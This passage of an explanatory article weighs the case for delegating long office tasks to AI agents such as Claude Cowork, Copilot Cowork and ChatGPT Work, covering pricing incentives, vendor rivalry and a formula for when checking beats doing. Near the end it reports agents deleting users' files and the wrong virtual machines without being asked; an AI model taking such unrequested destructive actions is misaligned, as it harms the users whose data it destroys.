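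The commercial products have moved towards the cloud. In March, Microsoft's Jared Spataro told Fortune (2026) that not working locally was "a feature, not a bug", and that Claude Cowork's local design limited it in companies. Anthropic brought Cowork to the web and phones in July. Since 6 October, all new Cowork tasks on its individual plans have run in the cloud, and users can't switch back, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Cowork can still open files in connected folders, but only while the desktop app is open. People who want new tasks to run only on their own computer have to use Claude Code. OpenAI still offers both local and cloud modes.

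#### OpenAI as supplier and competitor

Microsoft built Copilot Cowork with the technology behind Claude Cowork, according to its first announcement of the product, *Copilot Cowork*. At its general release, Copilot Cowork ran on Anthropic's models. On the day ChatGPT Work launched, GPT-5.6 became the preferred model in Copilot Cowork, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Copilot Chat. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and also buys access through OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). So OpenAI can earn money from an office worker who chooses Copilot Cowork over ChatGPT Work.

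This position isn't secure. Microsoft had made Claude the default in several of the same apps only two months earlier, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*. Microsoft then added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in September.

Microsoft also markets Copilot against its suppliers. In a post from its Ignite conference, Microsoft (2026) cites a report by the research firm GigaOm, which estimates that Copilot costs 63% less than ChatGPT and 84% less than Claude for an everyday user, at comparable quality. For advanced users, the gap with ChatGPT shrinks to 35%.

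### The money in long tasks

A project uses far more tokens than a question, so a vendor that charges by usage earns more when customers delegate bigger jobs. The clearest example is Copilot Cowork, which requires a Copilot subscription and then charges for each task based on the model, the information it retrieves, the tools it calls and how long it runs, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). The charge doesn't depend on whether the customer can use the result, so a failed budget review can cost as much as a good one.

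The incentive is weaker for individual ChatGPT plans. A Plus subscriber pays the same whether they run one long task or several, and each run adds to OpenAI's costs. OpenAI gains only if the subscriber stays longer, buys credits or moves to a more expensive plan.

Axios reports that on launch day Sam Altman told CNBC that "every enterprise now is thinking about spend" and said that Sol was 54% more token-efficient at agentic coding. Microsoft says its own tests found Copilot Cowork 30 to 40% cheaper per prompt than Claude Cowork, across 125 runs of 12 prompts with the same model in both products. Microsoft's description of the tests covers only cost, so it doesn't show whether the cheaper runs were as good.

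So far, agents haven't guaranteed OpenAI steady growth. Its revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters, when it launched Work. Revenue then stayed at about $50 billion a year from the end of September to the end of November, 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Insiders said customers hadn't increased their spending, and mostly blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. Landymore describes Anthropic as dominating the business market. In response, OpenAI pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses, as it also did in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

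Work launched alongside a new generation of models, so the revenue figures can't be used to tell how much of the earlier growth came from Work. But OpenAI has a strong financial reason to persuade businesses to delegate more.

### The argument for delegation

The companies' motives don't make their case wrong. It depends on four premises:

1. Agents can complete long tasks.
2. The user can state the goal well enough in advance.
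3. Checking the result costs less than doing the job.
4. Mistakes are rare or reversible.

#### Agents can complete long tasks

METR's time horizons have grown quickly. A more dramatic example came in September, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down.

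Agents can keep a very hard project going for days. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for a single agent.

But this project suited agents unusually well. Mathematicians had already defined what would count as a solution, a computer could check every step of the proof, and a failed attempt wasted only computing time. A budget review rarely has all three advantages, and it rarely gets 10,000 agents, as this project did.

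A proof checker can confirm the mathematics, but it can't show who deserves the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the main reason not to generalise from such successes. They see a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks, where it's easy to test whether the result is right, and open-ended ones, where people have to judge it. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, leading agents could do all the engineering, but expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

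Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests with better models. METR has already seen some progress on open-ended tasks. The gap may therefore narrow, but it was still large in November.

Most office projects contain both kinds of work. In the budget review, anyone can check whether the lines add up to the total, but deciding whether the trade fair was worth the extra money takes judgement. The manager can give the agent the reconciliation and the chart, and write the recommendation personally. The premise is then much safer, but the manager is delegating less than the "entire workflows" in OpenAI's announcement.

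#### The user can state the goal in advance

Much office work is repetitive, which makes it easier to specify. A team that closes its books every month can use last month's files as an example and store the format in a template. Anthropic advises users to "describe what done looks like", and OpenAI suggests starting with a familiar task. Both suggestions help because someone who knows the job can name the right files and notice what's missing.

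Unfamiliar jobs are harder because people often learn what they want by seeing a draft. The manager asks why marketing went over budget in June, gets two accurate slides, and then realises that the finance director will want to know whether it will happen again in July. The agent did what the manager asked, but the job isn't finished.

Companies also have rules that nobody thinks to mention, like the hidden ones in Zapier's benchmark. Shlok points out that the user still has to notice that something needs doing, gather the context and write a prompt. These steps can be a substantial part of the job.

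An agent can partly make up for an unclear goal by asking questions. Copilot Cowork turns a request into a plan with checkpoints, and Claude Cowork sends questions to the user's phone. The goal then only has to be clear enough at the start for the agent to know when to ask. However, agents sometimes guess instead of asking, and answering each question takes some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

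Microsoft's newer Autopilot agent can follow up on emails and manage a project without waiting for a prompt, but someone still has to decide what it should try to achieve.

#### Checking costs less than doing

It is often easier to check work than to do it. A manager can spend hours finding the invoice that explains an overrun, and then need only a minute to confirm that it's the right one. Whether this saves time overall depends on four quantities:

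- *T* is how many hours the job would take the person.
- *s* is how many hours it takes to instruct the agent, including answering its questions.
- *c* is how many hours it takes to check the result.
- *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds.

Suppose that checking always reveals whether the agent succeeded, and that the person does the whole job again if it failed. Delegating then takes *s* + *c* hours every time, plus *T* hours in the share of cases where the agent fails. On average it saves time when:

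```
s + c + (1 − p) × T < T

which simplifies to

s + c < p × T
```

Suppose the budget review would take the manager eight hours (*T* = 8), giving instructions takes 15 minutes (*s* = 0.25) and the agent succeeds half the time (*p* = 0.5). Delegation then saves time on average only if instructing and checking together take less than four hours. If checking takes one hour, delegation saves an average of 2.75 hours (4 − 1.25). If checking takes four hours, delegation loses an average of 15 minutes.

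The table shows the average number of hours saved for other success rates:

| Agent's success rate | 1 hour of checking | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| 50% | 2.75 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 5.15 | 4.15 | 2.15 |

An unreliable agent can still be useful if its work is quick to check. With one hour of checking, the manager breaks even at a success rate of only about 16%. Mathematics suits agents well for the same reason. When a computer does the checking, the person's checking time, *c*, is close to zero, and the agent may be worth using even if it fails many times in a row.

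Shorter jobs leave less time for instructions and checking. At Sol's completion rate of about 27% on OSWorld 2.0, a 1.6-hour job leaves only 26 minutes for both.

The formula counts every failed attempt as worthless, which is too pessimistic. The work that Epoch AI would have sent back still met many of its requirements. If the manager can repair a failed review in three hours instead of starting again, delegation takes 0.25 + 1 + 3 = 4.25 hours even when the agent *never* succeeds. That is still less than eight hours, if the manager can tell which parts to repair.

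##### Errors that checking misses

The more serious problem is the assumption that checking finds every failure. Let *m* be the probability that a job goes wrong and the check misses it, and let *E* be the cost of the resulting damage, measured in hours, on top of redoing the job. Delegation now saves time when:

```
s + c + m × E < p × T
```

Suppose the manager's one-hour check catches nine out of ten failures. The agent fails half the time, so *m* is 5%. Delegation is worthwhile as long as a missed error does harm equivalent to less than 55 extra hours of work. If the check catches only half the failures, *m* rises to 25% and the limit falls to 11 hours. A wrong figure that the manager corrects before a team meeting will probably do less harm than that, but one that leads the company to cancel a useful trade fair could do much more.

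Longer checks can therefore be worthwhile. Suppose a missed error would waste 100 hours. With the one-hour check, the left side of the formula is 0.25 + 1 + 5 = 6.25, above the limit of 4. If a two-hour check reduces *m* to 1%, the total is 0.25 + 2 + 1 = 3.25, and delegation saves time again. People make mistakes too, so a full comparison would count only the extra risk from using the agent.

Some of an agent's errors are much harder to find than others. Microsoft gives the example of a sales lead who asked Copilot Cowork to review a stalled pipeline. The agent returned a ranked list of deals at risk, with the neglected follow-up for each, and reduced a week of review to a morning. The sales lead can quickly check the listed deals by opening their records, but might have to repeat much of the week's work to find a deal the agent missed.

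Companies could measure all this, but AI suppliers' measures may leave out the most important part, the time people spend instructing the agent and checking its work. Microsoft's new analytics tool uses what Copilot Cowork did, how long that work typically takes a person, and the share the agent performed. As Microsoft describes it, the tool's estimate is close to *T*, with nothing subtracted for instructions or checking. An eight-hour budget review could therefore look equally valuable whether the manager spent one hour checking it or four.

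In January 2026, six months before Work was released, Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* reported that companies were still struggling to see productivity benefits from AI. Time spent checking AI output could be one reason, and slow organisational change could be another.

#### Mistakes are rare or reversible

This premise holds even if the agent sometimes fails. If Work makes a poor slide, the manager can delete it and lose little. In Anthropic's example of a good scheduled task, Claude prepares at 6 a.m. for a client meeting and leaves the follow-up email "drafted but unsent". The agent does most of the work and leaves the only step that would be hard to undo, sending the email, to a person.

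But agents can also take that step themselves. When Anthropic launched Cowork, it warned that the agent could delete local files if instructed to, and that it might misinterpret its instructions. OpenAI's models have deleted users' files and the wrong virtual machines. The users hadn't asked for either, so a carefully worded goal wouldn't necessarily have prevented these deletions.

Access limits, approval requests and backups reduce this risk. A company can let an agent edit its files much more safely if it keeps earlier versions.

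A mistake is reversible in practice only if someone notices it in time. A wrong total in a spreadsheet takes seconds to correct on the day the agent makes it. But if the total goes into a forecast and the company hires people based on that forecast, correcting the spreadsheet no longer undoes the damage.

The manager can keep the risk low for the June budget slides by having the agent work on a copy of the file and checking its total against the accounting system before the meeting.
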